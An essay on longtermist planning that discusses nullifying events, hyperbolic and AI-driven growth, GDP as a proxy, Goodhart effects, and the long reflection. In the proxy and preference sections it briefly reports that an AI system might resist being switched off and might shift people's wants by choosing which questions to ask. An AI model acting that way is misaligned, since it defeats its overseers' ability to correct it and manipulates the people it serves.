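Even a planner with δ = 0 has a reason to give distant effects less weight, because later events may cancel them. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) models this by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health in poor countries, which Tarsney estimates would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is reducing the risk of human extinction, for example through pandemic research.

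He counts only the benefits of the second option that arrive more than 1,000 years from now:

value = p · ∫ (E + S · n(t)) · e^(−rt) dt

Here t is the number of years after that date, and p is how much the money raises the chance that civilisation survives until that date. E is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, S is the yearly value of each settled star system, and n(t) is the number of systems settled. The last term is the probability that nothing has yet cancelled the difference the money made. A later catastrophe would cancel it, as would the arrival or evolution of another civilisation that would have replaced ours anyway. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events, and r is their yearly rate. Mathematically, r works like a discount rate, but it reflects a fact about the world rather than a preference for earlier dates.

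Tarsney chose most of his numbers to count against the second option. He assumes that if humanity devoted all its labour to survival for 1,000 years, its chance of surviving would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10^−14. In the cubic growth model, settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light and each star supports 300 million people. In the steady state model, people never leave Earth and civilisation stays at its present size for up to 500 million years. The table gives the value of the extinction grant when the public health grant is worth 1.

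| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Cubic growth | Steady state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |

With cubic growth, the extinction grant is better if r is below about 0.000135, or one event in 7,400 years. In the steady state, r must be below about 0.000000012, or one event in 83 million years. Tarsney thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth could alone exceed that threshold.

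The models respond so differently because value accumulates differently in each. In the steady state, making nullifying events ten times rarer makes the benefit last ten times as long, so it is worth ten times as much. With cubic growth, later years are also far more valuable, so the benefit can be worth 10,000 times as much. The effect weakens once settlers have filled the Milky Way and face the much emptier space around it. If r is 1 in 100,000, 99% of the benefits arrive within about a million years.

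Tarsney's use of cubic growth depends on settlers turning new resources into more people at a similar standard of living. If a fixed population shared those resources instead, and utility were the logarithm of consumption, total utility would rise only with the logarithm of time. The case for the extinction grant would then be much closer to the steady state result.

A constant r may look too pessimistic if ours is an unusually dangerous period. Thornley points out in *Summary* that the model allows for this, because r applies only after the first 1,000 years. Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object in their 2022 critique that this assumes too much, because someone who doubts that people can have lasting effects will mostly doubt that they can influence the next thousand years, and the model reduces that question to a guess about p.

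#### The role of tiny probabilities

Nobody knows r, or whether people will settle other stars, so Tarsney also averages over possibilities. He argues that it would be overconfident to put the probability of cubic growth below 1 in 1,000. If growth is cubic, he gives at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is one in a million or lower. He also gives at least a one-in-a-million chance that settlers will surround stars with computers that run the equivalent of 10^25 happy lives per star. These minimum probabilities make the extinction grant worth more than 100 billion times as much as the public health grant.

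Almost all of that value comes from the case in which three favourable but unlikely assumptions are all true. If they are independent, the probability of that case is 10^−12. Multiplying by p gives a chance of about 2 in 10^26 that the assumptions hold and the money makes the difference. Tarsney acknowledges that many people distrust expected value when it depends on such small chances, and he leaves open whether they are right. Someone who thinks that p is nearer to one in ten million, and that each assumption is more likely than not, would rely on much less extreme odds.

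Friedman and colleagues also notice that the calculation includes astronomically good futures but assumes that the remaining possibilities are not bad on average. Settlers might fill space with suffering, and a star full of computers running miserable lives could be as bad as Tarsney's best case is good. On his figures, the remaining possibilities would be bad on average if that outcome were more than about 3 × 10^-16 times as likely as the modest future with 300 million people per star. Friedman and colleagues don't think this overturns his result, because the good extreme may still be more likely than the bad one. But whether the answer is positive or negative then depends on how two tiny probabilities compare, and nobody can estimate them well.

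### Faster growth or a better chance of survival?

*Assumptions about the far future and cause priority* gives an example in which the choice between two projects depends on the assumed path of growth. Alice, Bob and Clara can spend 0.1% of the world's yearly output on one of the two. A growth project would immediately raise total utility by 1%. A survival project would reduce the risk of extinction in 100 years' time from 10% to 9.9%. They agree that there is no other risk of extinction and that life will end in 100 billion years regardless.

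Alice expects utility to grow at a constant percentage rate until the end. The growth project then makes every later year 1% better, while the survival project raises the expected total by only about 0.11%, so she chooses the growth project.

Bob expects people to discover the best uses of matter fairly soon. After that, utility can grow only as fast as they settle space, which is at most in proportion to the cube of time. The growth project still raises utility by 1% at first, but in the long run it only makes the same history happen sooner. If cubic growth has been under way for 1,000 years, a 1% gain puts people about 3.3 years ahead of schedule. Over 100 billion years, this raises the total by roughly one part in 7.5 billion. Bob chooses survival, which is worth about eight million times as much to him.

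Alice and Bob could have the same utility function, since they disagree only about a fact. But a planner who built either forecast into her utility function as a fixed rule would keep following that rule after the forecast proved wrong.

Clara gives each forecast a 50% chance and maximises expected utility. If Bob's future contains a thousand times as much value as Alice's, the survival project wins by a factor of about 110. If Alice's future is a thousand times larger, the growth project wins by a factor of about nine. Clara's method therefore favours whoever makes the most optimistic forecast, even though she thinks both forecasts are equally likely. The essay points out that Alice could always win by agreeing with Bob until his predicted growth rate falls below 3% and then insisting that growth stays at 3%.

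The essay suggests that Clara might instead divide the money according to how likely she thinks each forecast is. She will probably change her mind many times as evidence arrives, and a fund that moved all its money every ten years would keep losing the people and skills it had built up. This is a sensible reason to diversify, but it doesn't make Alice's forecast more plausible. Growth of 3% a year for 100 billion years would multiply utility by a number with more than a billion digits.

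Over shorter periods, the growth rate matters a great deal. If civilisation lasts only 500 more years, growth of 3% instead of 2% leaves the economy about 130 times as large at the end. But if growth must stop once output reaches 10^70 times its present level, the higher rate only means reaching that limit about 2,700 years sooner. For a civilisation that lasts 100 billion years, those 2,700 years are worth about as much as reducing the risk of extinction by one in 37 million.

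Supporters of faster progress can reply that nobody should trust a forecast across so many orders of magnitude, because physicists may be wrong about the speed of light and people may find kinds of value that hardly depend on matter. Neither possibility is a guide to planning. If present physics is that badly wrong, people are probably wrong about much else, including whether faster growth now would help. Civilisation would also have to survive for anyone to find out.

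The choice may not depend on the distant future. If seven billion people have an average of 40 years left, they would lose 280 billion years of life in an extinction. (Friedman and colleagues give a tenth of this, apparently by dropping a zero.) Tarsney quotes an estimate by Benjamin Todd which implies that $1 million could reduce the risk of extinction by one in ten million. That would save an average of 28,000 years of life among people already alive, nearly three times as many as the public health grant would save. With Tarsney's deliberately low figure for p, the same $1 million would save about two days.

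## What changes if growth is faster than exponential?

Physical limits will eventually slow growth, but it could speed up first. Growth is superexponential if its percentage rate keeps rising, and in some models the rate rises so fast that output becomes infinite on a particular date. A planner who uses such a model may find that no discount rate keeps total utility finite. Even if growth stops well before that date, people could within decades face conditions that would otherwise take centuries to arrive.

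### How growth feeds on itself

More output can support more researchers, whose ideas raise output further. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, models this feedback for human population with two equations. The population grows at a percentage rate proportional to the stock of knowledge, technology and infrastructure, and that stock grows at a percentage rate proportional to the population. If the two stay proportional to each other as they grow, doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate. Under exponential growth, that rate would be the same at any population size.

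With suitable units, growth of this kind has a hyperbolic form:

y = (T − t)^(−k)

Output y grows at a rate of k/(T − t), where t is the current date, T is the date at which output becomes infinite, and k sets how steeply it rises. With k = 1, output grows by 1% a year when T is 100 years away, 2% when it is 50 years away, and 10% when it is 10 years away. Each doubling in this case takes half the remaining time, so output doubles infinitely many times before T.

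### Why discounting doesn't help

If η is below 1, flow utility is proportional to y^(1−η), which equals (T − t)^(−k(1−η)). Let s be the time left until T. The total from s = 1 until T is then

∫₀¹ s^(−k(1−η)) ds = 1/(1 − k(1−η))

if k(1−η) is less than 1, and infinite otherwise. The table shows the result for k = 2.

| η | k(1−η) | Total utility up to T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 |
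| 0.6 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.51 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 0.5 or less | 1 or more | Infinite |

If η is 1 or more, as most published estimates imply, total utility stays finite, because utility then rises no faster than the logarithm of output.

Discounting cannot make the total finite in the infinite cases. Suppose T is 50 years away and δ is 5% a year. Utility just before T gets about 8% of the weight of utility today, and all earlier utility gets more, so the discounted total is still infinite. A higher δ lowers that percentage but never brings it to zero. With exponential growth, by contrast, any δ above (1−η)g makes the total finite even over an infinite future, and with cubic growth any positive δ is enough.

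An infinite total also makes plans impossible to compare. A plan with a 90% chance of reaching T and a plan with a 1% chance both have infinite expected utility, so the planner has no reason to prefer the first.

Physical limits would stop output before it became infinite, but if the utility function has low curvature, the planner's estimate of total utility depends mostly on a guess about where those limits are. Suppose k = 2 and output stops rising at some multiple of its starting level. With η = 0.25, people gain ten times as much utility before output reaches the limit if that multiple is 10^12 rather than 10^8, but with η = 0.75 they gain less than 1% more.

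### A doomsday with a date

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was about 7%. They reasoned that crowding holds back fruit flies in a jar, but people can cooperate, so a larger population might find better ways to keep itself alive. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the date had a margin of error of five and a half years.

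The table compares the formula with the years when the population passed several milestones, as given in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), and with a recent estimate.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

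The world's population stayed above the formula's prediction for more than three decades after the article appeared. Umpleby titled his 1987 article in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to falter around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts the population still ahead in 1994. The actual and predicted populations were nearly equal at the time, so the disagreement is small.

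After that, the gap widened quickly. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a United Nations projection of 8.30 billion people on 1 July 2026, growing by 0.83% a year, which implies about 8.33 billion on doomsday. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projection of 8.2 billion for July.

Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The population growth rate peaked in the early 1960s. The economic demographer Dean Spears explains that the population had boomed mainly because fewer children were dying, not because parents were having more. Death rates can only fall so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in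 1960.

The formula therefore kept matching the total population for about thirty years after growth had stopped accelerating. The growth rate it predicted doubled from 1.5% in 1960 to 3% in 1993, while the actual rate fell from its peak. Someone who checked only the total population would not have noticed the error until the 1990s.

The data also fitted other dates. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a curve with k = 1.17, which becomes infinite around 2100, fits reasonably well. Yakovenko describes an analysis of data up to 2000 that tried dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found k values of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14.

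Such small differences in k can decide whether the total is finite. Suppose a planner in 1960 values every year of human life equally, so that flow utility is proportional to N (the case η = 0). The total is then finite only if k is below 1. Von Foerster and his colleagues estimated k at 0.990 ± 0.009. Their formula gives about 19 trillion years of human life from 1960 until doomsday if k = 0.99, and an infinite number if k = 1, though the two population curves would look almost the same on a graph.

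Yakovenko finds that hyperbolic growth with k = 1 fits world population from 1700 to 2000 well, but would have reached infinity in 2030. To match the slowdown since then, he replaces the hyperbola with a curve that peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The new curve is also an extrapolation, and it may already be failing. The United Nations figure for July 2026 is above his peak, though he fitted a slightly lower series from the World Bank. The U.S. Census Bureau projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

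### Steps or a smooth curve?

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that, for most of history, larger populations grew faster because they produced more ideas. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the largest region, Eurasia, had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

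Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that economic growth had come in steps, with a long period of roughly exponential growth based on hunting, then a much faster one based on farming, and an even faster one based on industry. Output stays finite in this account, but another step of similar size could make the economy double in days or weeks.

In 2020 David Roodman added random shocks to a hyperbolic growth model and fitted it to world output since 10,000 BCE. In the fitted model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman did not take this literally, and growth in recent decades was slower than the model predicted.

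The sparse record of past growth can fit both smooth acceleration and a few sudden steps, which imply very different things about the next century. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) covers only 1 CE to 1973. Since then, extra output has no longer sped up population growth, because people have chosen smaller families as they have become richer. Machines that could do people's work might restore the link, since a richer economy could build more of them.

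### Would AI make growth explode?

Trammell sets out the simplest argument, which assumes that robots can make everything, including more robots. If each robot can build A robots a year, and the economy devotes a share s of its output to building them, the number of robots grows at a rate of s × A. This growth is exponential even without new ideas. If new ideas keep raising A, growth is superexponential until A reaches some physical maximum. Trammell notes that an octopus can produce 250,000 offspring in a year, so the maximum could be very high.

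Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not, partly because ideas may get harder to find. Economists summarise this with r, the number of times that technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If automated researchers improve themselves, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. Above 1, each round of progress adds more than enough research capacity to produce the next.

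*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and there were no other obstacles, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation.

In the simplest model, where research effort is proportional to the level of technology, k = r/(r − 1), which is 6 for r = 1.2 and about 2.1 for r = 1.9. If consumption rose in step with AI technology, total utility would be finite only if η were above 1/r, which is 0.83 for r = 1.2 and 0.53 for r = 1.9. Consumption would probably lag well behind AI technology, but a planner who used a low η without checking this condition could easily get an infinite total.

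*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that AI systems must keep becoming more capable and must also keep needing less compute to run, so that the same chips can support more automated researchers. If efficiency stalls, the number of automated researchers is fixed, and a fixed number cannot sustain exponential growth in the paper's model, let alone faster growth.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes two further sources of feedback. Discoveries in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI, output becomes infinite within six years with full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a roughly 50% chance that better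 software alone could sustain acceleration, 65% for better chip technology alone, and 80% for producing more chips.

Economists who expect slower growth mostly point to bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of tasks that all depend on one another. In a simple version, output is 1 divided by the sum of 1/x over ten tasks, where x is the amount of each task done. If x is 10 for every task, output is 1. If machines do an infinite amount of one task, output rises only to 1.11. If they do an infinite amount of nine, it rises to 10 and stays there until someone finds a way to do more of the tenth.

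Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data since 1950. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the later growth in private-sector productivity would not have happened. Automation also leads to more ideas, and so to more automation, but the resulting acceleration is slow. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060.

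These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated, a step they call heroic, and they warn in their draft of 29 March 2026 that the numbers may change. Earlier that month, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quoted figures from the same project suggesting that an explosion might not become detectable until after 2100.

The two sides disagree more about how soon machines will be able to do the last few tasks than about the mathematics. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once automation removes the final bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter but find that fast enough automation overcomes them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that bottlenecks may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers forward, because breaking one link in a chain can do great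 damage. An AI that was superhuman only at writing software could still help someone attack the financial system.

### One basket of goods, two GDPs

All these forecasts are of output or income, which economists measure with real GDP. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell argues that real GDP is a poor guide to which of several possible futures would be most prosperous.

Real consumption growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by the share of spending on each. If people spend 20% of their money on a good and its quantity rises by 1%, real consumption rises by 0.2%. This works well if everyone has the same tastes and richer people buy more of everything in the same proportions. But a billionaire spends a much smaller share of his money on food than a starving person does. Trammell and Jones note that economists have understood the resulting problem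 since the 1970s but often ignore it.

In Trammell's example, an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year once established. People can get only so much utility from either good. As food becomes plentiful, they spend a growing share of their money on quartets, so real GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. They have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and music as well, but measured growth is much slower.

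Real GDP also depends on the path an economy has taken. Suppose food output grows by 5% a year for 20 years. If the economy produces only food, real GDP ends up 2.65 times as high. If people spend half their money on quartets throughout, real GDP grows by 3% a year and ends up only 1.81 times as high. If quartets then disappear, real GDP falls below that level. People then have the same food as in the first case and nothing else, but their real GDP is at least a third lower.

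A utility function u(c) that takes real GDP per person as c would therefore assign two different utilities to the same basket of goods. No choice of η can fix this, because the error is in c. The planner is already using a proxy as the input to u, whether or not u is itself a good proxy for what people value.

Trammell also describes an economy in which prosperity explodes but GDP does not. Goods are numbered, and the productivity of making good n at time t is 1/(n − t), so productivity grows hyperbolically and the good becomes free at time n. No good can provide more than one unit of utility. People take as much as they want of the free goods and spend their money on the next few, which are still scarce. For example, digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are already effectively free, so readers spend their money on new books. By the time the output of a good becomes infinite, people spend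 nothing on it, so its growth no longer counts towards GDP.

In this economy, the quantity of each good grows hyperbolically, real GDP grows exponentially, and utility rises by the same amount in each period. The logarithm of GDP also rises by a constant amount each period, so it happens to have the right shape as a measure of utility here. But in the quartets example it would imply that inventing quartets made people worse off.

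GDP growth can also explode while people become worse off. If growth slows because people spend most of their money on things in fixed supply, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, a government could make it explode again by banning the rental of these things. People would then lose what they most wanted to buy.

Trammell gives about a one in three chance that some good in fixed supply will permanently hold back GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. If machines do automate everything, his middle range for peak growth runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about what people will want to buy.

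### Less time to learn what one wants

If output grows by 30% a year, it increases about 700-fold in 25 years. At 2% a year, that would take about 330 years. Trammell thinks this change is in some sense larger than the gap between bare subsistence and a middle-class life today. People who were 20 when it began would be only 45 at the end, and their choices at 20 would be weak evidence about what they wanted at 45.

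Growth hasn't always been fast enough for this to matter. Yakovenko calculates that ten thousand years ago the population took about 2,800 years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so hardly anyone would have noticed the world changing. In his fitted curve, that time has since fallen to about 64 years, which is shorter than many people's lives.

Regular reviews of a utility function also become less useful. Suppose output follows the hyperbolic form with k = 1, T is 50 years away, and people review the function every ten years. Output rises by 25% in the first decade, 33% in the second, 50% in the third and 100% in the fourth. All the remaining growth, up to whatever limit stops it, comes in the fifth decade, between the fourth and fifth reviews. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that people can keep gaining from incomplete proxies requires the world to change slowly enough between reviews, and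 under hyperbolic growth any fixed schedule eventually fails to meet that condition.

Faster technology might speed up reviews as well. Trammell considers whether machines could compress a thousand years of inventions and social change into ten. Those machines could presumably also help people debate and discover what they disagree about. But many preferences form only after people have lived with something for a while, as parents do with children, and machines can't easily shorten that experience.

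The population explosion ended partly because parents could change how many children they wanted, and did so within a few decades. A utility function fitted in 1960 and kept fixed would still favour the family sizes of that year.

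## What can replace a fixed utility function, and at what cost?

A planner who follows a written utility function can't adapt, as parents do when they change their minds about family size, unless someone builds in a way to change the function, and every way of doing so has drawbacks. She could write her uncertainty about people's values into the function, or make it depend on their wishes as those change. She could also postpone the irreversible decisions, or divide the resources among several rival functions.

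### Admitting uncertainty about the goal

Stuart Armstrong argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) that maximising expected utility is safe if the planner includes everything she knows about her uncertainty. His example is a robot on a row of three squares. One candidate utility function gives it a point for every turn it spends on the left square, and the other a point for every turn on the right. The robot is 50.1% sure of the first function and 49.9% sure of the second, and it can't learn more. A turn on the left is worth 0.501 points in expectation and a turn on the right 0.499, so the robot goes left and stays there forever.

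Armstrong points out that someone who cares only about the right square could have agreed to the robot's rule in advance, even though this looks like a Goodhart failure. If she didn't know which function the robot would find more likely, the rule gave her a 50% chance of getting all the turns. Alternating would have given her less than half of them, because the robot wastes turns crossing the middle square.

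Armstrong thinks we fear such outcomes because we know our real values have diminishing returns. Twice as much friendship with no fun is not as good as some of each. He therefore changes the example so that another turn on a square is worth 1/(ln n + 1), where n is the number of turns already spent there. The robot then keeps returning to both squares forever, however lopsided its beliefs are.

But the robot may stay on the first square for a very long time. Ignoring any loss from crossing, a robot that is 50.1% sure of the left square prefers the right one after two turns. At 90% it waits about 3,000 turns, and at 99% about 4 × 10^42. If the nth turn on a square were worth 1/√n instead, a robot that is 99% sure would leave after about 9,800 turns. How well this remedy works therefore depends on how quickly value diminishes at extremes that nobody has observed.

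Armstrong's earlier post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, deals with values that people can't identify. An agent has 1,000 units to spend. It knows of five things that people care about, and it knows that they also care about 100 of another 1,000 things, but not which 100. The table assumes that spending x on something raises it from zero to √x.

| What the agent maximises | Each of the five known goods | Each of the other 1,000 | Average of the 105 that matter | Lowest of the 105 |
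|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five known goods | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The expected average of all 105 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| The expected minimum of all 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The option in the last row suits someone who thinks that losing any one valued thing would ruin the future. It also makes the agent cautious about goods that take a lot of resources to provide. If 40 of the 1,000 take far more resources than the rest, the chance that people care about at least one of them is more than 98%, so the agent has to raise them all.

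The agent needs a complete list of things people might value, and must know that more of each is better. Armstrong conceded to commenters that his model doesn't handle other people gaming the system or values that change over time. A list drawn up in 2030 would also omit any good or harm that first appears later.

Uncertainty doesn't always make a planner more cautious. Suppose a proxy scores the status quo at 10, a moderate plan at 20 and an extreme plan at 100, and the extreme plan's true value is equally likely to be 150 above or below its score. The errors cancel out, so the extreme plan's expected value is still 100, and she chooses it. *All I know is Goodhart* shows that it helps to know that maximising the proxy would leave people worse off than doing nothing. She can then rule out the higher value, so she expects −50 from the extreme plan and chooses the moderate one. A commenter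 objects that she might switch to a different extreme plan that scores 99, because she may not be able to infer much about it from what she knows about the first.

Abram Demski objects more broadly in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) that the average of many slightly wrong functions is itself slightly wrong, so it may also fail under enough optimisation. Even if the true function is one of the candidates, the planner can choose a plan that makes things worse by that function. Suppose the true function has a weight of 40% and thirty wrong functions have 2% each. A plan that scores 1 higher on every wrong function and 1.4 lower on the true one raises the weighted average by 0.6 − 0.56 = 0.04, so the planner adopts it.

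Armstrong replied that the loss will probably be limited if the true function falls steeply when any important good runs short and the planner includes that information. Demski suggested that candidate functions fitted to the same evidence should mostly agree, so it would be hard to do well on most of them and badly on one, but he doubted that this would be enough. This argument is even less reassuring for the year 3000, because candidates that agree about ordinary lives can rank Bliss and Striving in opposite orders.

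The true function may also be missing from the candidates, or people may not have one. *AISC team report*, which studies milder forms of optimisation, adds that the best-looking actions usually lie where designers have little data about true value. There, the agent must rely on its initial guess about how far to trust the proxy. Extremal Goodhart can therefore affect the planner's probabilities just as it affected her utility function.

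The decision can also depend on how the utility functions are scaled. Suppose a planner thinks η is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, and faces the earlier choice between a guaranteed million times today's consumption and a gamble on 10^20 times. If she averages the two functions without rescaling them, she gambles whenever the chance of winning is above 3.7%, because the η = 0.9 function produces much bigger numbers. If she first rescales both so that the top prize is worth 1, she gambles only above 39%. Armstrong recommends rescaling so that no function dominates merely because of its units, but admits that every standard method introduces some distortion. The planner can't use her evidence about η to choose among these methods.

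### Changing the proxy, and knowing when to stop

A planner could instead keep a simple proxy and replace it when it begins to fail, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest. In the example where value is x + y and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, a planner at (4, 2) can make small changes that gain about four units of y for each unit of x she gives up, so her next proxy should favour y.

Neth objects that someone using a proxy can calculate this only if she can measure every feature and its contribution to true value, in which case she hardly needs a proxy. She must also hold constant every feature that her current proxy leaves out, including those she can't measure. Pursuing several proxies at once is safer than pursuing one, but they may all omit the same feature.

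Neth makes a more modest suggestion, which he calls chill optimisation. The planner pursues her best proxy, stops if things get worse, and then looks for a better one. She needs only a general sense of whether life is improving. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* (2026) supports this focus on improvement. It argues that optimisation stops being useful when further gains in the proxy no longer bring matching gains in the target, whatever the correlation between them.

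Stopping limits the damage but doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since a bad proxy may do harm from the start. Delayed harm is a more serious problem over long periods. Suppose each year of a policy adds one unit of value immediately and destroys two units fifty years later. If the planner stops as soon as the first harm appears, she has gained about 50 units, but about 100 units of harm are still to come.

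She also has to work out why things are getting worse. She might abandon a good proxy because of a drought, or keep a bad one because new inventions hide the damage it does. Neth adds that laws or institutions may oblige people to keep following a proxy, and that an AI system might resist being switched off, though he considers that problem easier than writing a perfect proxy. People's sense of whether things are getting worse also changes over several generations, as with the farmers who don't miss the forest.

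### Letting the function follow people's wants

A planner could avoid choosing a utility function herself by adopting a rule, F, that takes a state of the world and returns a utility function matching what people in it want. She then has to decide whose wants to use when judging a distant year.

Suppose people in 2030 love forests, and their descendants in 2090 will love farmland unless a planner intervenes. She could spend one unit of resources teaching the descendants to love forests instead, or the same amount teaching them to love bare concrete. They will get whatever they come to want, and concrete is so easy to supply that they would be delighted.

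| What the planner does | Score by wants in 2030 | Score by wants in 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves people alone, and they choose farmland | 2 | 10 |
| Teaches them to love forests | 9 | 9 |
| Teaches them to love concrete | −1 | 19 |

If F uses people's 2090 wants, she has an incentive to make people easy to please, as Carroll and colleagues found with their real-time rule. If it uses their 2030 wants, she has an incentive to stop those wants from changing, because whoever applies the rule in 2090 will serve the wants people have then.

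The version that uses present wants has an advantage over writing down a function once, because the planner doesn't know exactly what people want and so has a reason to ask them and accept correction. However, a commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* warns that repeated questions can shift people's answers, and that an AI system could exploit this if it chose the questions.

Another version uses the wants people would have had if the planner had done nothing. In the example, she would leave them alone. But she has to guess at a history that never happens, and once she has governed for five centuries, there may be no sensible answer to what people would have wanted without her. This version also defers to whatever wants people would otherwise have picked up from advertisers, parents and accidents.

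### Waiting and thinking

Other proposals would have people try to put off committing to any values until they understand them better. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there. Humanity would then spend a long time working out what it really wants before acting on its conclusions. Ord calls this period the long reflection. Suggestions for its length range from centuries to a million years. William MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years.

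With a zero discount rate, such a delay loses very little value. If a civilisation lasts 100 billion years and its yearly value grows with the cube of time, starting 10,000 years late loses about one part in 2.5 million of the total. Even a tiny improvement in people's values would justify that. At Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, though, the same delay would divide the value of everything afterwards by about 22,000, so the long reflection makes sense only for someone with almost no pure time preference.

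The main benefit of waiting is option value, the value of being able to choose later with better information, but preserving it can conflict with safety. Forethought imagines a strong world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%, through greater authoritarian control and less diversity. If civilisation's value would otherwise be 1, the expected value is 0.95 with the government and 0.99 without it. An encyclopaedia entry, *Long reflection*, suggests that such trade-offs may be so common that it makes little sense to treat safety and reflection as separate stages. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, similarly doubts that people could eliminate existential risks without making momentous, irreversible decisions.

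Robin Hanson goes further in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), arguing that countless small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require much more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, in effect a world government. People would grow used to a static society and come to see it as proper. If any small group could veto ending it, it might never end. For example, if fifty groups each had a veto and an independent 90% chance of agreeing to end it, the chance that all fifty would agree is only about 0.5%.

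Participants in the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replied that an endless reflection would still be better than extinction or a severe loss of what people value. Some noted that societies changed very slowly for most of human history. Another suggested that people could allow changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility depends on how much effort and coordination people will accept, so it isn't clear that any choice except total extinction is irreversible. This weakens the proposed rule, since the planner still has to decide how hard to reverse a change must be before she forbids it.

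One participant pointed out that Ord's reflection would take several centuries, whereas people will probably have built artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a century or two. People might therefore make the most important decisions before they finish reflecting.

A long pause could also make people worse at thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people who misunderstand the world fail at war, trade and engineering, and that the careful habits they learn there carry over into ethics. Without growth, people can gain mainly at one another's expense, so they use moral arguments to compete for resources. Ideas would then spread because they were enjoyable, flattering or dangerous to question. The essay's evidence is mostly a comparison between universities and private firms, which differ in many other ways. Competition also has a poor record of improving people's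 morals, since slave traders could run efficient businesses. The argument is stronger against a pause that stops economic growth than against one that postpones a few irreversible decisions.

Supporters of the long reflection hope that migration would show which societies people prefer. But MacAskill has also suggested capping each country's population so that none can dominate the others. The essay points out that once an attractive country reached its cap, people could no longer show their preference by moving there. Even without a cap, a pleasant society that raises few children might depend on migrants from less pleasant societies that raise more, so not every society could follow its example.

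A commenter on the essay adds that the reflection procedure would shape the result. People often form moral commitments in response to urgent problems, such as poverty or disease. If a reflective society had already solved those problems, its members might treat ethics more as a creative project to plan at length, like a novel, than as an urgent mission. The order in which they heard arguments and the wording their AI assistants chose could also affect their conclusions. Whoever designed the reflection would therefore have a large influence on the outcome, even without intending to.

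### Ceilings and shares

Bounding utility can limit the harm from a wrong utility function while people remain unsure which one is right. If every candidate function runs from 0 to 1, a function with a weight of 1% can change the weighted average by at most 0.01, however extreme the outcome, so no candidate can dominate the average just by assigning enormous values.

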